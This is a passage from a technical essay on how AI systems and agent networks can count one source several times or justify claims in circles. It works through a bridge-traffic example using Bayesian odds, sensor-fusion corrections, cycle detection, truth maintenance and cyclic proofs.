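The models seem to favour their own writing. At that stage of Replace One, the model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written web pages and 7.4% for pages by people. The model's articles answered the questions more directly, and GPT-5.2 rated them higher on most measures of quality, but the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3% among references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the models preferred the content of their own articles or the style.

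Collapse concerns the diversity of answers, and the study doesn't show that the answers became less true. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, because correct answers to a factual question should agree anyway. GPT-5.2 also rated the model's articles and the original pages as equally accurate. But the results bear on truth indirectly, because they show that a model's answers can come to agree for reasons unrelated to the subject. In one simulation, all ten first-round answers about the best video games named *Half-Life*, and by the tenth round it had dropped out. Nine runs of another question ended with different sets of names. If the council asks its assistant about the bridge ten times and gets 9,000 each time, the answers may agree only because of a page that the assistant wrote.

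Unlike the real web, the simulations received no new outside material, and Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that collapse is already happening on the web. They have some commercial interest in the subject because they work for Graphite Growth, which has its own tool for tracking prompts. The preference for self-authored references seems the more robust finding, since it appears after a single round and doesn't depend on what happens in later rounds.

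### Stored notes and messages from other agents

An assistant that saves notes and later retrieves the most relevant ones can end up reading its own text without going through the web. This works much like the Search simulation, except that the pool of notes may contain fewer outside documents. Druck and Smith tested articles, so their collapse rates may not apply to short notes about traffic. Notes are easier to control than web pages, though, because the same software writes and reads them and can label each one with its author and sources when it writes them.

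Messages between agents complicate this further, because each agent may have its own evidence. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, model a sequence of agents that each read some text, see the decisions of the agents before them, and then decide. They prove that the sequence eventually herds, meaning that every later agent makes the same choice because earlier decisions outweigh the text it has read. After that, further agreement adds no evidence, so if twenty agents agree that the bridge is overloaded, the evidence may come from only the first few.

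The proof assumes agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Jain and Krishnamurthy build such agents by attaching a Bayesian calculation to a language model, and agents without one may behave differently. Even so, it seems sensible to have each agent record what it concludes from its own reading before it sees the others' answers. A checker could then count the separate conclusions and ignore the later agreement.

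### Counting one report several times

In *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, Kumari describes how one source comes to look like several. A website tests a gadget and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third site rewrites the guide. An assistant that later searches for the gadget finds several pages that agree, all based on the same test.

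Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The odds of a claim after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the council gives odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 0.2) that the bridge carries more traffic than its designers intended. A report then states that it does, and such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5.

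If the assistant sees the same report again in another form and treats it as new, it multiplies the odds by 4 a second time. The odds rise to 4 and the probability to 0.8. After five copies, the odds are 1/4 × 4⁵ = 256 and the probability is 0.996, so counting one report repeatedly has moved the council from even odds to near certainty.

An exact copy of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the probability of the conclusion. But often nobody knows whether a second report is a copy. Suppose an author who investigates concludes that a bridge is overloaded with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. If there is an even chance that the second author simply copied the first, the second report will agree with the first with probability 0.9 if the bridge is overloaded and 0.6 if it isn't. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a probability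 of 0.5 to 0.6. If the second report were known to be independent, its agreement would raise the probability to 0.8.

A conclusion can have less support than its number of links suggests, even when the graph has no cycle. This happens when one note feeds two summaries and both summaries feed the conclusion, because both paths depend on the same note. The conclusion may still have well-founded support if the note records a real measurement.

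### Remedies from sensor networks

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors found the same fault and called it data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) illustrates it with restaurant reviews. A customer posts a poor rating, and a second customer, influenced by it, posts another. The first customer returns, takes the second rating as confirmation and posts a third, so the site has in effect counted one bad meal several times.

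One remedy is to subtract whatever the messages have in common. Suppose agents 3 and 4 have both taken in what agents 1 and 2 reported, and agent 5 hears from 3 and 4. Independent pieces of evidence add up on a logarithmic scale, so if agent 5 adds the messages from 3 and 4, it counts agents 1 and 2 twice. To subtract the extra copies, it should give the messages from agents 1 to 4 weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1. For any network, the weights for message n are wₙ = tₙ(Tₙ₋₁′)⁻¹. Here Tₙ₋₁ is a table of ones and zeros that records which earlier agents' information reached which others, directly or through another agent, and tₙ records which agents' information reached agent n. The prime means that the table's rows and columns are swapped.

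Agent 5 can make this correction only if it has the original messages from agents 1 and 2. If it didn't receive agent 2's message directly, exact removal is impossible, even if every agent understands the problem.

Likelihood ratios can show how much counting shared evidence twice changes a probability. Suppose two agents have read the same note about the bridge, and the note has a likelihood ratio of 4. One agent has also seen a photograph of a queue (ratio 2), and the other has seen a bus driver's complaint (ratio 3). The note, photograph and complaint are independent of each other. The agents report combined ratios of 8 and 12. An assistant that multiplies these counts the note twice and gets 96, which turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into a probability of 0.96. Dividing by the note's ratio of 4 gives 24, and the correct probability is 0.86.

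When nobody knows what the messages share, engineers can use covariance intersection, which gives up some precision for safety. Two estimates of one quantity, such as daily traffic, have variances P₁ and P₂ (a smaller variance means a more precise estimate). If their errors are independent, the combined variance P satisfies 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. Covariance intersection instead uses 1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂, with a weight w between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which both variances are 1. The independence formula gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, which is correct if the second estimate was a copy of the first.

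The method never overstates precision, however the errors are correlated, provided that the two original variances were not too small. It is pessimistic, though. As *State Estimation* (2026) explains, it treats all the data as fully correlated, so it can't use any independent information in them. For a single number like daily traffic, its result is no more precise than the better of the two estimates. It does better on a robot's position, where one sensor may measure distance well and another may measure direction well.

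The same weighting works for the two agents' likelihood ratios, though without the formal guarantee. With equal weights, the assistant multiplies the square roots of the ratios, √8 × √12, to get about 9.8, which gives a probability of 0.71. This counts the note once but the photograph and the complaint only half each, so 0.71 is too low. It is still a safer error than 0.96 if the council is about to spend money.

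Some methods need only partial knowledge of what the sources share. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes the methods for completely unknown correlation as mature and those for partial knowledge as an active research area. A simpler option is to avoid the problem by changing what the sources send. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that sensors exchange what is new in each reading, where possible, instead of their full updated estimates. Similarly, the agents could send the photograph and the complaint, and the assistant could combine them with the note.

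These methods were built for estimates with known error rates, and a language model's message rarely comes with a reliable likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for showing how badly a count of sources can mislead than for calculating the council's probability precisely.

### What the provenance record has to contain

Covariance intersection needs the least information. Each message must give an estimate and a valid measure of its uncertainty, and the messages must concern the same quantity, but no history is needed. An invented figure has no valid measure of uncertainty, but the method would still pass along the assistant's guess as it would a measurement.

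Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's method needs the shared messages and a full record of who received what from whom. They assume an administrator who can see the whole network. A company that runs all the agents could keep such a record, but nobody has one for the web. The origin-counting method of He and Yu requires less. Each item needs a list of its original sources, and everything derived from it must inherit the list. These lists are enough to stop the checker from counting one report five times, but not to determine how much weight each source deserves.

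Paraphrase can destroy any of these records if they exist only in the text. When an assistant rewrites a cited note as a fluent paragraph, it may drop the citation and turn "9,000 vehicles on 3 March" into "heavy daily traffic". Druck and Smith deliberately removed the citations and had the model expand each answer into an article, to imitate people who publish AI answers online. A reader of the finished article would see no sign of its origin.

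Comparing texts afterwards is unlikely to show whether one came from another, because a paraphrase can share few words with its source and independent reports on the same bridge can share many. A detector may show that a machine wrote the page, but not which machine or what sources it used. Druck and Smith also point out that a person may take the substance of an article from a chatbot but write every sentence themselves, leaving no machine-written text to detect. The software therefore has to record a text's origin when it creates the text, keep that record in a separate field that rewriting can't change, and copy it to every summary made from the text. A log of what each step read provides most of the information needed for this record.

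For web pages without such a record, the checker needs a default. If it treats them as copies of one another, the council's probability stays at 0.5 however many pages agree. This will sometimes discard real evidence. For example, five residents might each have counted the traffic and posted a figure without explaining how, and the checker would count their figures as one source. Small differences between the figures would be a reason to reconsider the default, since five honest counts would rarely all come to exactly 9,000.

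## Running the check on the graph

Once the checker has the claims, their justifications and a list of permitted starting points, an ordinary program can take over from the language model. The program can search the graph for cycles, or it can trace support from the starting points and find the claims that support never reaches. Both procedures are fast, but they can give different results when a claim has more than one justification.

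A longer version of the bridge argument shows the difference. The council now has the roadside counter's log and a set of design drawings. In the table, curly brackets group premises that a claim needs together.

| Label | Claim | Justifications |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | The counter logged 9,000 vehicles a day | starting point |
| o2 | The drawings give a capacity of 6,000 vehicles a day | starting point |
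| a | The bridge carries about 9,000 vehicles a day | {o1} |
| b | Queues form on the bridge at rush hour | {a, d} |
| c | People who drive across it arrive late for work | {b} |
| d | The bridge is too narrow for its traffic | {c} or {e} |
| e | The traffic exceeds the bridge's design capacity | {a, o2} |

Claims b, c and d form a circle. The bridge is too narrow, so queues form, so drivers are late, so the bridge is too narrow. But d also has a justification from e, which rests on the log and the drawings.

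### Searching for cycles

Each arrow in the graph runs from a premise to the claim it supports. A depth-first search follows each path of arrows as far as it goes before turning back.

1. Mark every claim as new.
2. Pick a new claim, mark it as open and follow one of its arrows.
3. If the arrow leads to a new claim, open that claim and continue from there. If it leads to an open claim, report a cycle. If it leads to a finished claim, ignore it.
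4. When a claim has no arrows left to follow, mark it as finished and go back to the claim before it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no new claims remain.

Starting from o1, the search might open a, b, c and d in turn. The only arrow from d leads to b, which is still open, so the search reports a cycle. It then goes back to a, opens e, finds that d is finished, and ends with o2. The search opens each claim once and follows each arrow once, so its running time is proportional to the number of claims plus the number of arrows (seven and eight here).

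Listing every cycle takes much more work than finding one. Ten claims that all cite one another contain 1,112,073 different cycles. Looking for strongly connected components, the largest groups in which a path leads from every claim to every other, is more practical. Every cycle lies inside one component, and the ten claims form a single component.

In 1972, Robert Tarjan published a way to find all the components with one depth-first search. The program numbers the claims in the order it opens them and places each one on a stack. For each claim, it also records the lowest number it has reached from that claim, counting only claims still on the stack. If that number is the claim's own when the program finishes searching from it, the program removes the claim and everything above it from the stack. The removed claims form one component.

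In the example, o1, a, b, c and d get the numbers 1 to 5. The arrow from d to b gives d a lowest number of 3, and the program passes this number back to c and b. Since 3 is b's own number, the program takes d, c and b off the stack together as one component. Each of the other four claims forms a component by itself. The running time is still proportional to the number of claims plus the number of arrows.

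### Building support from the starting points

The other procedure uses the justifications themselves, so it knows which premises belong together.

1. Accept the starting points and put them in a queue.
2. For each justification, count the premises that the program has not yet processed.
3. Take the next claim from the queue and subtract one from the count of every justification that uses it.
4. If a count reaches zero and the program has not yet accepted the claim which that justification supports, accept the claim, record the justification and add the claim to the queue.
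5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty.

Processing o1 completes the justification of a. Processing o2 leaves the justification of e needing only a. The program processes a next, which completes the justification of e. Then e completes one of the two justifications of d, d completes the justification of b, and b completes the justification of c. The program therefore accepts the claims in the order a, e, d, b, c. Processing c also completes the other justification of d, but the program has already accepted d.

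The order shows that the support is not circular, because every claim comes after all the premises in its recorded justification. A person can check this by reading down the list, without trusting the program that produced it.

The program crosses off each premise of each justification at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of claims plus the total number of premises. Twenty claims with two justifications each allow 1,048,576 ways to choose one justification per claim, but the program doesn't have to try these combinations. It can accept each claim using the first justification whose premises are all crossed off, because accepting a claim never makes another claim harder to accept.

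### When the two checks disagree

Suppose the drawings turn out to belong to another bridge, and the checker withdraws o2. Building support upward now accepts only o1 and a, because e needs o2, b needs d, d needs c or e, and c needs b. The cycle search still reports {b, c, d}, since none of the arrows in the cycle has changed. A checker that rejected every claim in a cycle would have been wrong to reject b, c and d before the withdrawal, although rejecting them is now correct.

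The two checks give different results because d has two justifications. The arrows from c and e to d are the same whether d needs both claims or just one, so a cycle search can't distinguish these cases. If no claim has more than one justification, every claim in a cycle needs its predecessor in the cycle, so none can have well-founded support. The two checks then give the same result for cycles, but only the upward procedure also catches chains that end in a guess.

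A simpler rule might keep any claim whose premises are currently accepted. When o2 is removed, this rule drops e. But it checks each claim separately, and c still supports d, b still supports c, and a and d still support b. So it keeps b, c and d, although nothing outside the circle shows that the bridge is too narrow.

It seems best to build support upward first and then run Tarjan's search on whatever is left. In the example, the council would learn that e fails for lack of o2, and that b, c and d support only one another. Some cycles among accepted claims may also deserve a look, but many are not faults.

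### Unfounded sets

In logic programming, a group like {b, c, d} is called an unfounded set. A logic program consists of rules such as "d if c", and each rule corresponds to a justification. *Efficient Computation of the Well-Founded Semantics over Big Data* (2014) gives the definition that Van Gelder and colleagues published in 1991. For rules without negation, a set of claims is unfounded if every rule for every member has a premise that is already false or belongs to the set. The rule for b has d as a premise, the rule for c has b, one rule for d has c, and the other has e. Because e is false after the withdrawal and the other premises belong to the set, {b, c, d} is unfounded.

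The smallest interesting case is a program with two rules, "p if q" and "q if p", in which both p and q are unfounded. *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models* uses this program as its example. It also describes unfounded sets as containing claims whose derivations lead to loops or infinite chains, so the infinitist's endless chain would fail this test too.

The definition covers guesses as well as loops, because a claim with no rules has no rule that could break the condition. *SLT-Resolution for the Well-Founded Semantics* defines the greatest unfounded set as the union of all unfounded sets. In the example, this is {o2, b, c, d, e}, exactly the claims that the upward procedure leaves out.

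This match holds for any finite graph without negation. Every justification of a rejected claim contains at least one rejected claim, since otherwise the justification's count would have reached zero. The rejected claims therefore form an unfounded set. No accepted claim can belong to an unfounded set, because the first member the program accepted would have a justification made entirely of claims outside the set.

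### Truth maintenance systems

AI researchers met this problem in the 1970s, when programs that reasoned in logical steps had to take back some of their assumptions. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a subsystem that records every justification and works out which claims the program should currently believe. *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) gives a fuller account. A claim is "in" if it has a valid justification and "out" if it doesn't. A claim and its negation can both be out, so being out doesn't mean a claim is false.

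Doyle shows the danger with three equations. F is x + y = 4, G is x = 1, and H is y = 3. At first the program accepts F and G and derives H from them. Then G loses its original support, but H gains an independent justification, so the program derives G from F and H. Finally, H loses that new justification. A program that evaluates each justification separately will keep both G and H, because each follows from F and the other, even though only F still has independent support. To prevent this, Doyle's system keeps a non-circular proof for each accepted claim, which he calls its well-founded support.

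The system also allows a justification to depend on the absence of support for another claim. An assistant might accept that the counter was working as long as it has no reason to believe the counter was broken. This is useful for default assumptions, but a new claim can then overturn an old one, so the argument that accepting a claim never does harm no longer holds.

Reasons that depend on a lack of support can also be circular in new ways. If the assistant trusts the counter only when it has no reason to trust a hand count, and trusts the hand count only when it has no reason to trust the counter, it can consistently accept either one. If it should accept a claim only when it has no support for that claim, neither accepting the claim nor withholding acceptance is consistent. Doyle considers rules like this bugs and says that, in his experience, they usually come from confusing "out" with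 "false".

*Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) turns Doyle's informal description into exact algorithms. A set of claims is *founded* if its claims can be ordered so that each has a justification from earlier ones. It is *closed* if it contains every claim that has a valid justification from the set. After o2 is withdrawn, {o1, a} is both founded and closed. The simpler rule keeps {o1, a, b, c, d}, which is closed but not founded.

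Finding a set that is both founded and closed can be very slow when the graph includes justifications from absence. Beck cites a proof that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Doyle's algorithm can also run forever on some inputs, and for the rule "x if not x" it accepts x and records x as its own support. When checking generated claims, it would probably be better to keep such rules out of the graph and have a person review the default assumptions.

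### Adding and withdrawing claims

An assistant that works for hours keeps adding and withdrawing claims. The program could safely rebuild all the support after every change, which is practical for a few thousand claims, but it usually doesn't need to rebuild everything.

When a new justification arrives, the program checks whether it is complete and whether the claim it supports is still unsupported. If both are true, the program accepts the claim and continues upward. Suppose that after the drawings are gone, a traffic officer records a rush-hour queue. This record becomes a new starting point, o3, and gives b a second justification. The program accepts b, then c, then d. The claims in the circle have well-founded support again, but the support now enters at b instead of d.

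Withdrawal takes more care. Beck's procedure for removing a justification does nothing if the claim it supports is using a different one. Otherwise, the procedure marks that claim and every claim whose recorded support runs through it as unknown, then works out their status again. When o2 is withdrawn for the first time, the procedure marks o2, e, d, b and c as unknown but leaves o1 and a alone. It finds that o2 and e have no valid justification. An unknown premise doesn't count as support, so none of b, c and d can become accepted, and the procedure marks all three as out. The simpler rule fails because it doesn't mark the claims as unknown first and lets b, c and d count as premises while their own status is in doubt.

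The recorded justifications affect how the program handles later changes. Suppose somebody finds the right drawings after the officer's report and restores o2. Claim d now has two complete justifications, but the program still records c as d's support. If the officer then retracts the report, the program marks b, c and d as unknown, accepts d again through e, and then accepts b and c, so all three claims survive with different support.

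Another method works out each claim's support in advance for many possible withdrawals. In *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), one program draws the inferences and a separate system records them. The system gives each claim a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the claim follows. If the starting points are the assumptions, the label of a is {o1}, and the labels of b, c, d and e are all {o1, o2}. After the officer's report, b, c and d each have two sets in their labels, {o3} and {o1, o2}. To see which claims would still have support without o2, the council only has to look for labels with a set that doesn't contain o2.

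The circle can't create false support, because going around it produces only the same sets or larger ones, and the system discards the larger ones. The labels also show that o3 alone is enough for d, which a flat list of d's three sources would not. The disadvantage is that labels can get very large. With 20 starting points, a single label can hold up to 184,756 sets. A report based on a few measurements should be manageable, but one based on hundreds of web pages might not be.

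### *Grounded Continuation*

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to conversations with language models. Its verifier is meant to catch a model relying on something already abandoned in the conversation. A language model called the Interpreter sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program then applies the operations to a record of claims, premises and attacks. The examples in the table are about the bridge.

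| Operation | Effect on the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds an active claim with no premises | "The counter logged 9,000 vehicles." |
| Hypothesize | Adds an active claim and lists its premises | "The bridge may be too narrow." |
| Support | Adds evidence to the premises of an existing claim | "Drivers do arrive late." |
| Undermine | Adds an attack and marks the claim as weakened | "That log covers a holiday." |
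| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "Those drawings show another bridge." |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered | "The counter may include bicycles." |
| Resolve | Marks a claim in good standing with no recorded attack as resolved | "Agreed, it is too narrow." |
| Question | Adds an open question but no claim | "Why is traffic so heavy?" |

A claim is in good standing if its label is active or resolved. To check a new statement, the program starts at the statement's record and follows its premises, their premises, and so on. It accepts the statement if every claim it reaches, including the statement itself, is in good standing. A statement with no record fails. The check doesn't need a language model, and its running time is proportional to the number of claims plus the number of links.

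Two claims that cite only each other would pass this test. Suppose the record lists "queues form" and "the bridge is too narrow" as each other's only premise, and nobody has challenged either. The walk goes from one to the other and back, then stops because it has already visited the first. Both claims are active, so the rule accepts both.

He et al. do not test this case, but their appendix allows for it. They prove that the walk always ends, "even when dependency links form cycles", and their proof about retraction also covers such cycles. They assume that attacks form no cycles but make no such assumption about premises.

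One of the paper's test dialogues, in which three engineers try to work out why a web service is failing, seems to contain a loop. In turn 12, the hypothesis that repeated login attempts have overloaded a shared database is added to the record. Its premise is an earlier hypothesis about a login bug. In turn 13, the engineers accept the database hypothesis as subsuming the login hypothesis, and the published algorithm then adds the database hypothesis to the login hypothesis's premises. This loop may well be harmless, because error logs also support the login hypothesis, but the rule would accept the loop even without the logs.

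The rule also treats every active claim with no premises as a starting point. If the assistant guesses that the bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day and nobody objects, later statements may rest on the guess. This fits He and colleagues' aim of checking a statement against what people have said in the conversation, but it doesn't show that the figure comes from an actual count.

In other cases the rule is too strict, because each claim has a single list of premises that mixes joint requirements with alternatives. In the bridge example, the rule correctly rejects b, c and d when o2 is withdrawn. But if the traffic officer's report then supports b, the rule still rejects b, because the walk from b still reaches o2 through d and e. Storing each justification separately and building support upward through the claims in good standing would fix both problems, as long as the process starts only from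 permitted starting points. The check would still take linear time.

The record depends on the Interpreter, which He and colleagues tested on the engineers' dialogue. They wrote its 13 turns themselves and ran each model five times. The table gives the results for the most helpful of three prompts, which defined the operations, gave examples and showed the model the current record at certain points. F1 combines precision and recall into a score of at most 1, and the last column shows how often a model got every operation in a turn right.

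| Interpreter | F1, all turns | F1, four key turns | All operations right, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 29% |

Every model did worse on the key turns, where a claim's standing changes or somebody raises a new possibility, and where mistakes matter most. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scores cover only the choice of operation, so an Interpreter could correctly label a turn as Support and still attach the evidence to the wrong claim.

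The Interpreter had much less trouble with plainer text. On ReviseQA, a benchmark that edits the premises of a logic problem step by step, GPT-4o as the Interpreter recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that took away a premise of the conclusion. Engineers who change their minds mid-sentence are harder to follow than a list of edits, and an assistant's working notes may resemble the engineers' words more than the list.

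### What a retraction affects

He and colleagues also ask which claims are affected when a premise is withdrawn. A one-step query returns the claims that cite the premise directly. An iterated query also returns the claims that cite those claims, and so on until it finds no more. If o2 is withdrawn, the one-step query returns only e, while the iterated query returns e, d, b and c.

The two queries were compared on 64 scenarios from medical and financial case files, using the correct links supplied by the benchmark. The iterated query returned exactly the right steps in all 64 scenarios, and the one-step query did so in 13. The one-step query found 66 of the 198 dependent steps. This is good evidence that indirect dependence is common in such files. It is weak evidence for the program, because He and colleagues had confirmed that the benchmark's correct answers were exactly the steps reached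 by following the links, so any program that followed the links properly would have been right in all 64 scenarios.

GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it received only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When it received the benchmark's full outline of a case, which lists every chain of evidence and its links in about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and included one extra step in each of the other three. The program's main advantage here is that its query takes less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns of conversation, and needs no call to a model.

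The iterated query finds every claim with a recorded path to the withdrawn premise, which can include claims that have enough support without it. With the traffic officer's report in place, the query would still return b, c and d after o2 is withdrawn, although all three remain supported. The results are therefore best treated as claims to check again, much as Beck's procedure treats its unknown claims.

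The verifier helps models answer questions when facts change. One benchmark feeds a model a stream of numbered facts and later replaces 35% to 40% of them. On questions that require several linked facts, five models answered 4% to 13% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 64% to 74% with the verifier. Removing outdated facts explains only part of this gain. GPT-4o mini rose from 6.5% to 22.8% when the same search tool looked only at current facts, and reached 71.5% when the program also followed the links between them. The gains were smaller in long conversations on open topics. Pooled over the five models, the verifier scored higher than retrieval when a premise had changed (0.249 against 0.202) and slightly lower when none had (0.347 against 0.353).

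### Checks based on attacks

Some checkers record which claims attack one another instead of which support one another. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) turns a language model's explanation of its answer into a network of arguments and attacks, then tests whether the main argument survives. If new evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, ARGUS looks for the smallest change that restores the result the user wants. On two question-answering and fact-checking datasets, Xiao and Li report a relative improvement of 10.3% in faithfulness over the best earlier method of this kind.

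One of the tests in ARGUS uses grounded semantics. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set, until nothing changes. The first round adds the arguments that nothing attacks, and later rounds build on those. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks them, neither enters the set. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a claim as contested if it rests only on such arguments.

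A network that contains only attacks doesn't record circular support. If b, c and d support only one another and nothing attacks them, all three are accepted in the first round. *Beyond Natural Language* avoids this by making each argument a complete, checked piece of support and by giving missing support its own label before it considers any attacks. A checker that uses attacks should likewise build support upward first, so that a claim cannot pass just because nothing attacks it.

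## Telling harmless loops from faulty ones

Building support upward and then running Tarjan's search gives the checker a list of loops, and some of them may be sound arguments. A proof by induction uses the claim it is proving, and a careful model often goes back to check an earlier step. The checker can judge each loop with four questions:

1. Does every link in the loop offer support? If a link only records a recheck, the checker should remove it.
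2. Does the loop assert facts or prove conditionals? "If A then B" and "if B then A" can both hold when A and B are false.
3. Does each pass round the loop reduce something that cannot shrink forever? If it does, the loop may be a valid induction.
4. Does any claim in the loop have adequate support from outside it? If so, that support can spread to the other claims.

If none of these questions clears the loop, its claims are all unsupported.

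In the loop from the narrow bridge to the queues, to the late drivers and back, each claim supports the next. But the claims all describe one actual bridge, and each pass returns to the same bridge at the same hour instead of a smaller case. Only outside support, such as the traffic officer's record of a queue, can justify them. If the record makes the queue 80% probable, the loop can't raise that probability, because any support that returns to the queue came from the record.

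Suppose the assistant multiplies the daily traffic figure by 365 to get a yearly one, and later repeats the multiplication. The second calculation is harmless because it uses the same inputs, not the answer. If the assistant instead divides the yearly figure by 365 and gets the original 9,000, it has checked its arithmetic. Treating that result as confirming the daily count would be circular, because the yearly figure came from that count.

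### Equivalence proofs

Proving A from B and B from A shows that the two claims are equivalent, but it establishes neither of them. For example, if a whole number n is even, it equals 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 4k² is even too. If n is odd, it equals 2k + 1, so n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 is odd. So if n² is even, n must be even too. Together, the two arguments show that n is even exactly when n² is even, but they don't show that either number is even. If n is 7, for instance, both are odd.

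A proof that n is even if and only if n² is even supposes each claim in turn to show that the other follows, without asserting either. An extractor could easily turn this into a cycle, with "n is even" supporting "n² is even" and the other way round. To remove the cycle, the checker should record the two conditionals as separate claims and keep the suppositions out of the list of asserted facts.

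Mathematicians sometimes build such loops on purpose. To show that A, B and C are all equivalent, they can prove B from A, C from B and A from C, which takes three proofs instead of six.

An argument becomes faulty when it treats a conditional claim as an established fact. For example, the assistant might show that queues form on the bridge exactly when traffic exceeds 6,000 vehicles a day, then write two pages later that "as shown above, queues form". The council can use the equivalence to infer queues from a high traffic count, or a high count from queues, but somebody still has to observe one of them.

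### Induction

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². This is true for n = 1, because 1 = 1². If the sum of the first n − 1 odd numbers is (n − 1)², then adding the next odd number, 2n − 1, gives n² − 2n + 1 + 2n − 1 = n². The argument uses the formula to prove the formula, but each case relies only on the one before it. Case 4 rests on case 3, case 3 on case 2, and case 2 on case 1, which needs no other case.

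If a checker merges all the cases in a proof by induction into a single claim, "the formula holds", it will find that the claim supports itself. It should keep the case number in each claim. Because it can't list infinitely many cases, it has to check the first case and the general step separately.

The general step alone doesn't prove the formula. Suppose somebody claims that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² + 1. If this were true for n − 1, adding 2n − 1 to (n − 1)² + 1 would give n² + 1, so the step works. The formula is still wrong for every n, but the proof fails only at the first case, where the sum is 1 and the formula gives 2.

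The quantity that gets smaller must also be one that can't shrink forever. Whole numbers from zero up and the lengths of finite lists qualify. Fractions don't, because they can keep shrinking without end, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

### Cyclic proofs and the global trace condition

In a cyclic proof, a later step links back to an earlier claim without a separate induction rule to justify the link. *The Complex(ity) Landscape of Checking Infinite Descent* (Cohen, Jabarin and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a proof that every natural number is even or odd. The example defines 0 as even, the number after an odd number as even, and the number after an even number as odd.

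1. Let x be a natural number. The claim is that x is even or odd.
2. If x is 0, it is even.
3. Otherwise, x = y + 1 for some natural number y.
4. If y is odd then x is even, and if y is even then x is odd. It is therefore enough to show that y is even or odd.
5. This is the claim in step 1 with y in place of x, so the proof links back to step 1.

Step 5 can use the claim being proved without begging the question because it applies the claim to y, which is smaller than x. Suppose some x were neither even nor odd. It couldn't be 0, so y would be a smaller number that was also neither, and the same argument would then give a smaller one still. A sequence of natural numbers can't decrease forever, so no such x exists. *Complete Cyclic Proof Systems for Inductive Entailments* (2017) traces this form of argument, called infinite descent, to Fermat.

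A larger proof may contain many loops, and the *global trace condition* covers them all at once. A trace follows a quantity from step to step along a path through the proof, switching to another quantity only if that one is no larger. The condition requires every infinite path to have, from some point on, a trace that strictly decreases infinitely often. In the example, the only infinite path repeats steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 forever. Its trace follows x, then y, then y under its new name x. The traced quantity drops by one at step 3 on every pass, so the proof meets the condition.

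The condition guarantees soundness for the same reason the small proof works. A false claim with a cyclic proof would produce an endless series of numbers that never rises and keeps falling, which is impossible. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) applies the condition to claims about computer programs.

Two claims can also prove each other this way. *Global Trace Condition for Injective Transition Graphs* (Berardi and de' Liguoro, 2026) gives the example of the claims that every even number is natural and that every odd number is natural. Every even number other than 0 is one more than an odd number, and every odd number is one more than an even number, so each claim relies on the other for a smaller number. The trace therefore falls twice on each pass around the loop.

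If step 3 had merely renamed x as y, the proof would have the same structure but prove nothing. Wright, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Infinite Descent Criteria in Isabelle/HOL*, call a loop with no decrease a flat cycle. They give a machine-checked proof that a graph with a flat cycle always fails the condition. They also show that when no two loops overlap, the condition holds exactly when each loop descends on its own.

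When loops overlap, checking them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose two loops start at the same claim about whole numbers x and y. One lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, and the other does the reverse. Each loop has a quantity that falls, but a path that alternates between them returns to the same values after every two passes and can go on forever.

Overlapping loops can also be sound. Wright and colleagues use a program that turns a list of lists into one list. Its main function passes the first inner list and the remaining lists to a helper. The helper moves items out of the inner list one at a time by calling itself, and calls the main function on the remaining lists when the inner list is empty. A path that stayed in the helper forever would keep shortening the inner list, and one that kept returning to the main function would keep shortening the outer list. Neither list can shrink forever,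 so the program must stop.

Sometimes the shrinking quantity is hard to see. In *Circular Induction*, Lucanu, Roşu and colleagues (2026) prove that interleaving an endless list of 0s with an endless list of 1s gives the list 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The prover compares and removes the first two items of each list, one pair at a time, and is then back at the original claim. The lists don't get shorter, but if they differed anywhere, the first difference would move two places nearer the front on each pass, which can't go on forever.

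The prover must compare and remove an item before it uses the claim. Otherwise, Lucanu and colleagues point out, it could prove that a list of 0s equals an alternating list. Their program, CIRC, prevents this by "freezing" the claim, which restricts where the prover may apply it.

### What the check costs

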